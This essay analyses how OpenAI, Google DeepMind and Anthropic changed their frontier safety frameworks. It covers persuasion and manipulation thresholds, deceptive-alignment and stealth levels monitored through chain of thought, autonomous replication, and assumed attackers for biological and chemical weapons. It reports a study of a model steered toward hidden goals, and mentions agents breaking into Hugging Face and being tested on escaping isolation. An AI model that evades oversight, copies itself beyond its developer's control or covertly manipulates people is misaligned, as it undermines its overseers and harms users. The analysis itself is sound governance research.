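OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, one day after publishing version 2 of the framework. OpenAI (2025) described this as the first launch under the new framework and reported that neither model reached High in any of the three Tracked Categories. It did not rate persuasion. In the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing test results for major releases only for Tracked Categories, so it no longer has to tell the public how persuasive its models are.

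Later research makes the decision harder to defend. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. These experts are a higher bar than the typical human content OpenAI used to define its Medium level in 2023. The donations also show people acting on what the AI told them, while the ChangeMyView test only recorded how evaluators graded an argument.

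The preprint weakens the case that persuasion can't be measured. It does less to settle the dispute over severity, since getting people to donate is very different from causing thousands of deaths, and people who regret donating can decide not to give again. It also doesn't show that AI has become a "country-wide change agent". But it suggests that the capability kept growing after OpenAI stopped rating it, which is a good argument for at least making persuasion a Research Category.

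As of September 2026, OpenAI had not restored persuasion to the Preparedness Framework and was still applying the April 2025 version to its Astra model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, now has a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI could use the rewrite of the framework it announced in August 2026 to reverse its decision, or at least to say which criterion persuasion fails.

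## Why did Google DeepMind add manipulation as a risk?

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The company said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. But the research it appears to mean is older than the framework, so it doesn't explain the timing. The company published its main experiment on manipulation six months after the change.

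### Four versions and their reasons

The table lists the risk domains in each version and the main reason Google DeepMind gave for them. ML R&D (machine learning research and development) means using AI to build better AI.

| Version | Risk domains | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, ML R&D | Early research suggested that future models were most likely to pose severe risks in these areas |
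| 2.0, February 2025 | CBRN, cyber, ML R&D, deceptive alignment | Version 1.0 had dealt mainly with misuse, and the field should prepare for AI that undermines human control |
| 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, ML R&D, with misalignment as an exploratory area | Research on manipulation, and the danger of undirected action by models that can speed up AI research |
| 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, ML R&D and misalignment (merged) | A lower tier of thresholds would help spot less extreme risks sooner. No reason for the merger |

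Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the risks were still beyond the reach of existing models. In the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind listed chemical, radiological and nuclear risks and misaligned AI as risks it might add later, and it added them all in version 2.0. It wrote in version 2.0 that it might add more domains, but it didn't mention manipulation in the plans it gave in either version.

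Version 3.0 of the framework also changed existing thresholds. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the definitions were "sharpened" to identify the most critical threats. Yet two of the new definitions are less precise than the old ones. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI progress, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The old threshold for help with major cyberattacks required costs to fall at least tenfold, while the new one requires enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

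In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a safety assessment of one of its models, Google DeepMind says it wanted to assess expected real-world harm more directly, instead of looking mainly at capability in isolation. That is reasonable, since a tenfold saving on a harmless attack does no harm. But outsiders have much less basis for arguing about "severe scale" than about whether a model had cut costs tenfold.

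### From deceptive alignment to stealth

Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, which Google DeepMind defined as the risk of AI systems deliberately undermining human control. The company said in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it did not know how likely the capabilities this would require were to arise, but thought the field should prepare. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the update came a week before an international AI summit in Paris.

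The company set two thresholds, called Instrumental Reasoning Levels. At Level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. To address this, the company proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. At Level 2, the company cannot rule out the danger even with monitoring, and it proposed only further research.

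In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept both levels almost word for word but moved them to a section on misalignment that it called "illustrative only". It attached no criteria to them for deciding whether a model's risk was acceptable. It also dropped version 2.0's plan for developers to make a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) and test their monitoring against a model trying to evade it.

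Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* led with the danger that a model might stop people from turning it off. Flynn and colleagues mentioned this danger, but version 3.0 has no separate threshold for it. Google DeepMind made a firmer change for models that can accelerate AI research. It extended its safety reviews to large-scale use of these models inside the company, because they might act without direction and developers would probably build them into their own work.

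The Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1 are thresholds in their own right, unlike the company's alert thresholds, which are only early warnings. A model that reaches a Tracked Capability Level needs a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, but no safety case. The company has set two so far, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness.

The stealth level is the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, slightly reworded, so Google DeepMind moved the same capability from its "severe" tier to its "significant" tier. But it also attached real requirements to the level for the first time since calling it illustrative. Once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable.

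Google DeepMind removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 without listing the removal in the change log. The remaining Critical Capability Levels in the merged domain all concern accelerating or automating AI research. A model could therefore become too stealthy for monitoring to control without reaching any of these levels, if it was bad enough at AI research. Such a model may be unlikely, but version 2.0 had a threshold for it.

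*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review written at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, called the lower tier good practice but the stealth definition "notably vague", since it was unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model had met it. Google DeepMind already has tests it could use. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. But version 3.1 does not name these tests or say what score would count.

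Google DeepMind announced version 3.1 in a short passage, dated 17 April 2026, that it added to its September 2025 blog post. The same reviewer wrote that this version was the only update without a press release, which is right only in the sense that it had no separate announcement. The passage mentions the new tier and the longer account of risk management but leaves out two of the main changes, the merger of the misalignment domain and the higher security level for misuse.

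### What counts as harmful manipulation

A model reaches Harmful Manipulation Level 1 if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change has to happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 left this definition unchanged.

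The interaction requirement makes the threshold narrower than OpenAI's old persuasion category, which also covered written articles. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) also describes the threshold in terms of direct interaction between people and AI. A scammer who uses a chatbot to talk victims out of their savings fits the definition well, but a propagandist who publishes thousands of model-written posts doesn't seem to.

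Google DeepMind's framework does not list the "identified" contexts. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, the company said it had focused on high-risk domains that its internal experts judged "least remote". Its later experiment covered public policy, finance and health. The choice of contexts could decide whether a model reaches the threshold, so leaving it out of the framework gives the company a lot of discretion.

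Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is "nascent", and it warns that the threshold and its assessment may change substantially. But the threshold comes with stronger commitments than the misalignment levels that version 3.0 also called exploratory. Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation, and a model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case before external release. The company also recommends a security level for that model's weights.

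That level was modest at first. Google DeepMind argued that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, which it saw as reasons to avoid security measures that would greatly hinder innovation. In version 3.1 it raised the recommended level but kept this argument in the table almost word for word. The argument is consistent with the higher level if the extra measures hinder innovation only a little, but the company didn't say that they do.

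### The evidence in September 2025

Flynn and colleagues said the new threshold builds on the company's research into the mechanisms of AI manipulation. They didn't name a paper in the text of the announcement, but the threat model in the Gemini 3 Pro report is based on *A mechanism-based approach to mitigating harms from persuasive generative AI*, by El-Sayed and colleagues. The paper came out in April 2024, a month before version 1.0 of the framework.

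El-Sayed and colleagues divided the harms of persuasive AI into two kinds. Process harm occurs when a model bypasses someone's reasoning, regardless of what the person then decides. Outcome harm results from the decision, and includes financial loss, physical injury and damage to democracy. Google DeepMind uses only outcome harm in its framework. The distinction was useful for writing a threshold, but classifying possible harms doesn't show that an AI model can cause them on a severe scale.

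Unpublished tests may also have influenced the decision. When the new version came out, a representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed manipulation evaluations that included studies with human participants. Outsiders could not check the results at the time.

Google DeepMind reported the first results in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but it was not significantly better than earlier models and did not reach the alert threshold. These results came too late to have motivated the September change, although the comparison shows that Google DeepMind had tested more than one earlier model.

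European rules may also have influenced the decision, though the company did not give this as a reason. The EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, much as Google DeepMind does. Version 3.0's rules for annual reviews also use "systemic risk", a term from the Act. This evidence is only circumstantial, but European influence would help explain why Google DeepMind added manipulation to the framework in 2025 and not in 2024, when the research already existed.

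### The experiment of March 2026

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) provided most of the missing detail in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated their opinion again.

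About a third of the participants flipped through information cards that favoured one side. Another third chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The researchers called this non-explicit steering. For the last third, they used explicit steering, telling the model to pursue its hidden goal with specific manipulative tactics.

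The researchers measured whether people's existing opinions became stronger and whether opposing opinions flipped. They also tested behaviour. In the policy experiments, for example, participants could agree to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus ($3 in the US) to a fictional non-profit. In the finance experiments, people could stake a smaller bonus on the investment strategy they had just chosen. The table shows the statistically significant differences, with the three countries combined.

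| Subject | Opinions strengthened | Opinions flipped | Agreed to a further step | Gave up or staked money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More with AI than with cards | More with AI than with cards | More with AI than with cards | No difference |
| Finance | More with AI, most with explicit steering | More with AI than with cards | No difference | More with AI than with cards |
| Health | Less with non-explicit steering than with cards | Most with explicit steering | No difference | No difference |

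Telling the model to manipulate people made it use manipulative tactics much more often, but usually didn't make it more successful. Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the policy outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging outsiders and raising doubts about a person's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These correlations were exploratory and don't establish cause.

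The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change opinions and some small decisions more effectively than static text. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because a participant who changed their mind after an honest argument also counted as a success. Akbulut and colleagues suggested that the chatbot may have done well in finance because conversation helped people engage with the technical details. No group talked to a straightforward, unbiased chatbot, so the study cannot separate the effects of manipulation from those of a helpful conversation. Earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* (2025), which the paper cites, found that models persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of factual information.

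The researchers also couldn't test severe harm, since deliberately causing it would be unethical. They treated small changes in belief and behaviour as an indicator of larger risks. That may be the best anyone can do in a laboratory, but staking a dollar is very different from harm at severe scale. King called the result the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world". That claim seems less accurate than King's own caution that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

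The results also varied a lot by subject and country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. The model had the least effect on health, but this may partly be because the health cards used as a baseline, which resembled reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that developers should test manipulation in the settings where people will use a model. They named mental health, companionship and romance as other possibly relevant contexts. People could plausibly be more vulnerable in those contexts than when choosing between two fictional supplements.

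### Did the two companies disagree?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have disagreed much about the facts. OpenAI had rated its models no higher than Medium for persuasion, and Google DeepMind's first published result was also below its alert threshold. Both expected society to provide part of the defence.

Measurement problems explain a little more of the difference between the companies. Both acknowledged that the tests were immature, but Google DeepMind labelled its threshold exploratory and kept developing the tests. OpenAI could have done something similar under its Research Categories, so measurement problems alone can't explain its decision.

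OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks differ most clearly in which risks they cover. Under OpenAI's criteria, a harm that is both slow and reversible doesn't qualify for a Tracked Category. Google DeepMind also thought that manipulation was relatively slow, but it kept the risk in its framework and used the slowness to justify lighter security. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind sets no numerical minimum for severity, and it includes psychological harm and "democratic degradation" among the outcomes it considers. A manipulated election could therefore count as severe for Google DeepMind even if nobody died and the economy was unharmed.

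Google DeepMind's approach is better for a risk that is still poorly understood, because it obliges the company to keep looking for it. OpenAI could reply that a vague threshold is of little use, and that ordinary rules on model behaviour can work without one. Some evidence supports this reply. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports tests by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, of how often newer models tried to persuade people on extreme topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 almost never did so on uncontroversially harmful topics, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor. But the tests measured models' willingness to persuade, and Google DeepMind's threshold concerns their ability, so a company could do well on one and badly on the other.

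OpenAI's decision may even make Google DeepMind's threshold less demanding. When Google DeepMind decides whether it can release a model that has reached the threshold, it may consider marginal risk, which is low if similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards. If OpenAI released a highly manipulative model without adequate protections, Google DeepMind would find it easier to justify doing the same.

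## Why did autonomous replication stop triggering stronger safeguards?

Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability of an AI model to acquire resources, such as money and computing power, and use them to run copies of itself without human help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all covered some form of it in their first frameworks and later reduced its role. The table shows what each company changed and the reason it gave.

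| Company | First form | Later form | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One of two triggers for ASL-3 (2023) | A checkpoint for further testing (2024) | At the levels first considered, the abilities don't require ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | Part of Model Autonomy, a category that could block a release (2023) | A Research Category (2025) | The threat model isn't mature enough |
| Google DeepMind | Part of the Autonomy domain (2024) | No such domain from version 2.0 onward (2025) | None in the log |

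### Anthropic's original trigger

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it saw two general sources of catastrophe: people misusing a model and a model spreading by itself. Because developers' methods for steering AI were imperfect, a model that could spread might act against its designers' wishes and cause a disaster that nobody intended. Anthropic therefore made "autonomous replication in the lab" one of its two triggers for ASL-3.

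The test consisted of tasks that would take a competent expert roughly two to eight hours. They were easier than real replication but required some of the same skills. The five examples in the policy included adding a feature to open-source software and basic hacking in a test environment. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low to get a warning before a model became dangerous.

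Anthropic thought a model at this level would probably fail to survive in the real world, or even to get past simple security measures around its own weights. The company was more worried about theft. A thief could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and there was a small chance that better training techniques would later let the stolen copy survive and spread. Anthropic planned to address the more serious ability to survive and spread at the next safety level, ASL-4. Its early guess at what would require that level included a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

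### From trigger to checkpoint

In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, which prompted more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. The test tasks still took an expert two to eight hours, but they now covered software engineering skills that could be precursors to either replication or automated AI research. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it for the full research threshold, publish an update on its progress and consider whether other risks needed thresholds. It also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by then. The first policy had required Anthropic to pause training if a model met the threshold before the required measures were ready.

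In the change log, Anthropic explained that the old trigger had been "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. It now believed that autonomous replication, at the levels it had first considered, would not require ASL-3. The company cited no test results and didn't describe what it had learned about the threat, so this is more a conclusion than a reason. The best support for the change is Anthropic's view in 2023 that a model at this level couldn't get past simple security. But Anthropic already held that view when it created the trigger, so it can't explain why the company changed its mind.

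A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum copy of the company's announcement, complained that Anthropic hadn't explained why replication no longer triggered stronger safeguards, or why the company had replaced it with automated AI research, which seemed much riskier to the commenter. The complaint is slightly unfair because the log gives Anthropic's reason immediately after the passage the commenter quoted, but that reason doesn't answer the commenter's question.

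The old test had weaknesses. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, objected in *Responsible Scaling* (2024) that passing half of these tasks was difficult to translate into a level of risk to society. Commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical forum post about version 2.0, also disagreed about whether the threshold applied to the five example tasks or to all tasks of that kind. If the five were a random sample, a model able to pass exactly half of all such tasks would have a 50% chance of passing two or fewer, and so of appearing to be below the threshold. Anthropic had described the five tasks as placeholders and expected to improve them. These problems were a good reason to write a better test, but they don't show that replication needed no threshold.

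The same post points out that Anthropic used to write about "containment", which includes stopping a model from stealing its own weights, but later wrote only about "security". It concedes that the original ASL-3 measures weren't really about self-theft either. The post also claims that replication survived in the policy only as a parenthetical example. That slightly understates its role, because Anthropic's definition of the checkpoint still listed models that earn their own revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations".

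### The higher threshold that never arrived

Anthropic's argument applied only to the weak form of replication. The company had said in 2023 that real-world replication might require ASL-4, and the 2024 log entry does not contradict this. But when it added thresholds above ASL-3 in 2025, it did not include one for real-world replication.

The checkpoint was still there in May 2025, but Anthropic no longer promised to reconsider its list of thresholds when a model reached it. Instead, it had made a general promise to reconsider the list whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It did move to stronger safeguards that month, activating ASL-3 protections for some of its models, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). That would have been a natural time to decide whether real-world replication needed a threshold.

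Version 3.4 has thresholds for weapons, automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but none mentions replication. The misalignment threshold refers to models with a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation", but the harm it describes is sabotage by systems people already rely on. A model that quietly ran copies of itself on rented servers would not necessarily meet it. In its brief log entry for version 3.0, Anthropic didn't explain what happened to the checkpoint.

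### OpenAI's narrow definition

When OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category in April 2025, it kept thresholds for self-improvement because it considered the danger distinct and plausible and already had separate tests for it. It said the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature" but that both could become Tracked Categories later.

This explanation is more informative than the one OpenAI gave for dropping persuasion, because here the company identified what was missing. But it didn't say which part of the replication threat model was immature. It might not have known how a self-copying model would cause severe harm, or it might have known but lacked a good test. More research could address either problem, but outsiders can't judge OpenAI's progress without knowing which one it meant.

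The definition OpenAI adopted is also very demanding. A model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, either on instruction or on its own initiative, and it must do this without using capabilities from any Tracked Category. OpenAI would treat a model that spread by breaking into other people's computers as a cybersecurity problem, and would count it as a replication problem only if it could cause severe harm some other way. It is hard to imagine what a model that met this definition would do, which may be one reason the threat model is immature.

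The category also has no practical consequences yet. If a model reaches High in any Tracked Category, OpenAI's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment, and its entry on undermining safeguards requires protections that withstand that behaviour. For replication, the only response OpenAI lists is converting it to a Tracked Category. OpenAI promises to review its research periodically and have the Safety Advisory Group consider updating the framework, but it doesn't specify what evidence would justify a conversion.

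### Google DeepMind's missing domain

Google DeepMind removed its Autonomy domain and added deceptive alignment in version 2.0, in February 2025. The company's wish to prepare for AI that undermines human control explains the addition but not the removal, since a model that acquires its own resources and runs copies of itself is an obvious example of a system that people might struggle to control.

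The deceptive alignment thresholds concerned evading oversight, not acquiring resources or making copies, so they did not replace the autonomous replication thresholds, though they may have seemed to. A criminal could order an obedient model with no hidden aims to copy itself widely. A model could also be very good at deceiving its overseers and still be unable to rent a server. If Google DeepMind believed that its other domains covered the danger, it should have said so in the log.

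### Is replication dangerous by itself?

A reasonable argument supports all three changes, though none of the companies sets it out in full. A model that earns money and runs more copies of itself may be a nuisance or a criminal enterprise, but to cause mass casualties it would need another dangerous ability, such as making weapons or attacking infrastructure. The frameworks already have thresholds for those abilities. A separate replication threshold would therefore apply either to a fairly harmless model, for which the safeguards would be wasteful, or to a dangerous one that should already have crossed another threshold. OpenAI's definition closely follows this logic because it excludes any harm that depends on a Tracked Category.

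The argument overlooks how replication weakens safeguards. A developer can retrain a model, monitor its users, block accounts or switch the model off only while the developer controls the computers it runs on. If the model is running copies of itself elsewhere, the developer loses most of these options at once. Replication can therefore put a risk beyond the developer's control even if the model's other abilities stay the same.

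OpenAI accepts a version of this reasoning. It created Research Categories partly for capabilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine its protections against other risks. In its cybersecurity entry, it warns that a model that was skilled at hacking and had long-range autonomy could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. If a model could copy itself to outside servers, OpenAI would also find it much harder to argue that a misaligned model could not persist long enough to do harm. OpenAI therefore has good reason to test for replication even if copying alone causes no harm.

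In 2023 Anthropic thought a company shouldn't wait for a complete threat model before setting a threshold. It compared its safety levels to "building the airplane while flying it" and expected to act on many of the provisions before it could specify the rest. The replication trigger followed this approach, and Anthropic later replaced it partly because it was provisional. But a provisional threshold can also trigger expensive precautions for no benefit, and if this happens often, the company may stop taking its own warnings seriously. Anthropic's checkpoint was a sensible compromise for weak replication because it kept the warning without the automatic response. OpenAI's Research Category is a weaker compromise because the company hasn't published a capability level at which it would have to act.

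### What later tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has since reported that models' success rate on its tests of skills related to replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautioned that these results don't show that a model could replicate itself under real conditions.

The 60% figure doesn't show that models have crossed Anthropic's old 50% threshold, because the two sets of tasks are different and Anthropic counted one success in ten attempts as a pass. The institute's caveat also matches the distinction Anthropic drew in 2023 between replication in the lab and in the real world. The results are evidence about replication in the lab, which Anthropic no longer thinks requires ASL-3.

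These test results still weaken the case for leaving autonomous replication alone. Anthropic limited its 2024 judgement to the levels of ability it had first considered, and a rise this large suggests that models may soon exceed those levels. OpenAI's complaint about immature threat models is also harder to defend now that an outside body has measured many of the component skills for two years. However, the tests only partly answer that complaint, because they don't show how a self-copying model would cause severe harm.

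Restoring the original trigger might change little at Anthropic, which already applies ASL-3 protections because of weapons risks. Those protections are designed mainly to stop people from misusing or stealing a model. A threshold for real-world replication would be more useful if it required the company to show that a model could not copy itself out of the company's systems.

None of the three companies appears to have restored a replication threshold as of October 2026. OpenAI has come closest in practice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI cut its research systems off from the live internet and began using teams of its strongest models to test the barriers. The models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. Escape is the first step in replicating without permission, but OpenAI has not tied the results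 of these tests to the Research Category. It could do so in the framework rewrite that Constantin reported in August, for example by making replication a Tracked Category once a model succeeds in escaping.

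## Who is the assumed attacker in biological and chemical thresholds, and how has that changed?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for attackers who would struggle to make a biological or chemical weapon without an AI model's help. They differ more over skilled attackers who could use a model to create something new. OpenAI narrowed its coverage of experts in 2025, and Google DeepMind now describes attackers by their resources instead of their skill. Anthropic has described its skilled attacker in three ways since March 2025. Its latest wording no longer requires the weapon to be far worse than COVID-19, but it does require the model to replace a world-leading specialist rather than merely help.

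### The wording side by side

In the table, a novel agent is one that isn't already known as a weapon or threat.

| Developer and version | Attacker's skill | Attacker's resources | Agent | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Not specified | Not specified | Any | Catastrophic | Search engines and textbooks |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2, lower threshold | Undergraduate science degree or similar | Funding and up to a year | Any CBRN weapon | No minimum | Online resources of 2023 |
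| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2, upper threshold | Entry-level PhD biologists | Moderately resourced state programme | Any CBRN weapon | No minimum | The world of 2023 |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4, non-novel | Undergraduate science degree or similar | Not specified | Known, chemical or biological | Serious potential for catastrophe | Not specified |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.2, novel | Expert-backed team, as an example | Moderate | Novel, chemical or biological | Far beyond COVID-19 | Not specified |
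| Anthropic 3.3 and 3.4, novel | Recent PhDs from top programmes | Millions of dollars | Novel, chemical or biological | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI beta, High | Basic training, or an expert | Not specified | Any CBRN threat for the trainee, novel for the expert | No minimum | Existing resources, such as textbooks |
| OpenAI beta, Critical | Anyone, an expert, or no human at all | Not specified | Known for anyone, highly dangerous and novel for the expert | Up to millions of deaths | Existing resources |
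| OpenAI version 2, High | Basic technical background | Not specified | Known, chemical or biological | More frequent terror attacks | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI version 2, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Not specified | Highly dangerous and novel for the expert | Up to millions of deaths | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | Expert or non-expert | Not specified | Known or novel, biological only | Severe | Other means of causing harm |
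| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Not specified | Low | Any CBRN threat | Mass casualties | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 and 3.1, critical level | Not specified | Low to medium | Any CBRN threat | Severe | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, tracked level | Not specified | Low to medium | Any CBRN threat | Significant but not severe | No generative AI |

For any given weapon, a threshold is easier to reach if it assumes a more capable attacker, because the model has to contribute less. The model would have to supply nearly all the knowledge for a beginner but might only need to fill one gap for a team of experts. OpenAI and Anthropic now set thresholds for helping beginners with known weapons and experts with novel ones. These thresholds don't cover a model that helps only experts, and only with known weapons. OpenAI used to rate such a model Medium, but it abolished that level in 2025.

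### The beginner

The three companies' shared concern about beginners reflects an emerging consensus, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three. The forum says a model crosses a critical threshold when its specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers would normally need. It acknowledges that some developers have further thresholds but treats this one as the core.

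Anthropic's first policy set the threshold at a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe. The company expected non-state attackers to benefit first, but the policy did not specify how skilled the attacker was. In version 2.0, Anthropic specified someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Its main worry was that there are many such people, so a model that could help them would greatly increase how many could cause this sort of damage. Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

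Anthropic assumed that the attacker was a beginner who lacked expertise but had funding and up to a year to spend on the project. It compared what this person could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted that this comparison was hard to make in practice, but a fixed baseline at least captures the total help available to an attacker.

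Anthropic was unsure where to set the threshold, so it supplemented the published wording with a confidential list of specific weapons capabilities that would require stronger protections. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Keeping the list secret is sensible because attackers could use it as a guide, but the company could also change it without recording the change in the public log. Version 3.4 doesn't mention the list.

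In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic kept the same assumed attacker, a beginner, but added a requirement that the weapon have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Read literally, the earlier threshold would have covered help with a crude chemical weapon that could injure a few people, so the new requirement suits a policy on catastrophes. It also gives the company more room to argue that a model doesn't meet the threshold.

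In version 3.0, Anthropic also resolved an inconsistency in version 2.2. The detailed definition had counted help with any of obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon, while the summary required help with both getting a weapon and deploying it. Anthropic kept the summary's wording, which a model is less likely to satisfy.

The beginner OpenAI assumes as the attacker has barely changed since 2023, but version 2 of its framework drops a clause about people with even less training. The beta rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone at all to create a known CBRN threat. Without that clause, a model that could guide a complete layperson through making a known weapon would be rated High. A Critical rating would require OpenAI to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards that level requires.

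OpenAI did not mention the deletion in its change log. It may have thought that giving more people access to a known weapon increased an existing danger, and so belonged under its new definition of High, but the number of possible attackers would grow enormously.

### A trial with real beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. On the main measure, completing the whole workflow, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded, a difference well within what chance could produce. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

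The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people in either group completed the workflow that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trial also lasted one summer, while Anthropic's assumed attacker has up to a year, and developers have since released much stronger models.

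A result like this wouldn't necessarily have allowed Anthropic to relax its precautions under the old policy. Version 2.2 required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it, and failing to find a significant effect doesn't show that there isn't one.

None of the three companies' change logs cites the trial. OpenAI's only log predates it, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind published log entries in 2026. This omission isn't very serious for the thresholds on beginners, because the trial mainly helps show whether a particular model has reached a threshold, not where the threshold should be. The trial also has little bearing on Anthropic's 2026 revisions to its other weapons threshold, which concerns skilled teams and novel agents.

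### OpenAI's experts

Under the 2023 beta, a model reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat of any kind. It reached Critical if the novel threat was highly dangerous, comparable to a new "CDC Class A" agent. OpenAI used that term for agents that have high mortality and spread easily.

In 2025 OpenAI deleted the High clause on helping experts with novel agents and kept the Critical one almost word for word. Helping them with a highly dangerous agent was already Critical and remains so, but helping with a weaker one no longer reaches either threshold.

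OpenAI had given a good reason for including the deleted clause. It regarded the creation of a weak novel threat as a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, against which defences such as vaccines would be much weaker or might not exist. A model that could help create a weak novel agent might soon be able to help create a far worse one.

The High threshold, which concerns help to beginners, may still provide a warning, because a model that could help an expert invent a highly dangerous biological or chemical threat would probably also teach beginners well. But helping a beginner depends on clear instruction and patient troubleshooting of known techniques, while helping an expert depends more on scientific insight. A model could therefore, in principle, reach Critical for its help to experts without having reached High first.

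OpenAI gives a partial explanation in its change log, where it says it now reserves Critical for new kinds of threat. That principle would have supported moving all novel agents to Critical, but OpenAI left the weaker ones out altogether and doesn't mention this in the log.

OpenAI also narrowed the Critical clause on automation. In the beta, the clause covered a model that could use connected tools and equipment to make a regulated or novel CBRN threat from start to finish without human help. The version 2 clause covers only biological threats, so a model that could do the same with a chemical weapon would no longer be Critical on that basis.

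This fits OpenAI's wider decision to concentrate on biology. The company promises safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats could be more severe. This is a reasonable use of limited testing time, but the results could mislead if a model were much better at chemistry than at biology.

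### Anthropic's three skilled attackers

Anthropic's first threshold for skilled attackers, added in version 2.1, concerned moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. A model would reach it by substantially improving these programmes' ability to develop CBRN weapons, for example by designing a novel weapon, speeding up existing work or greatly lowering technical barriers. Anthropic defined this more precisely as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

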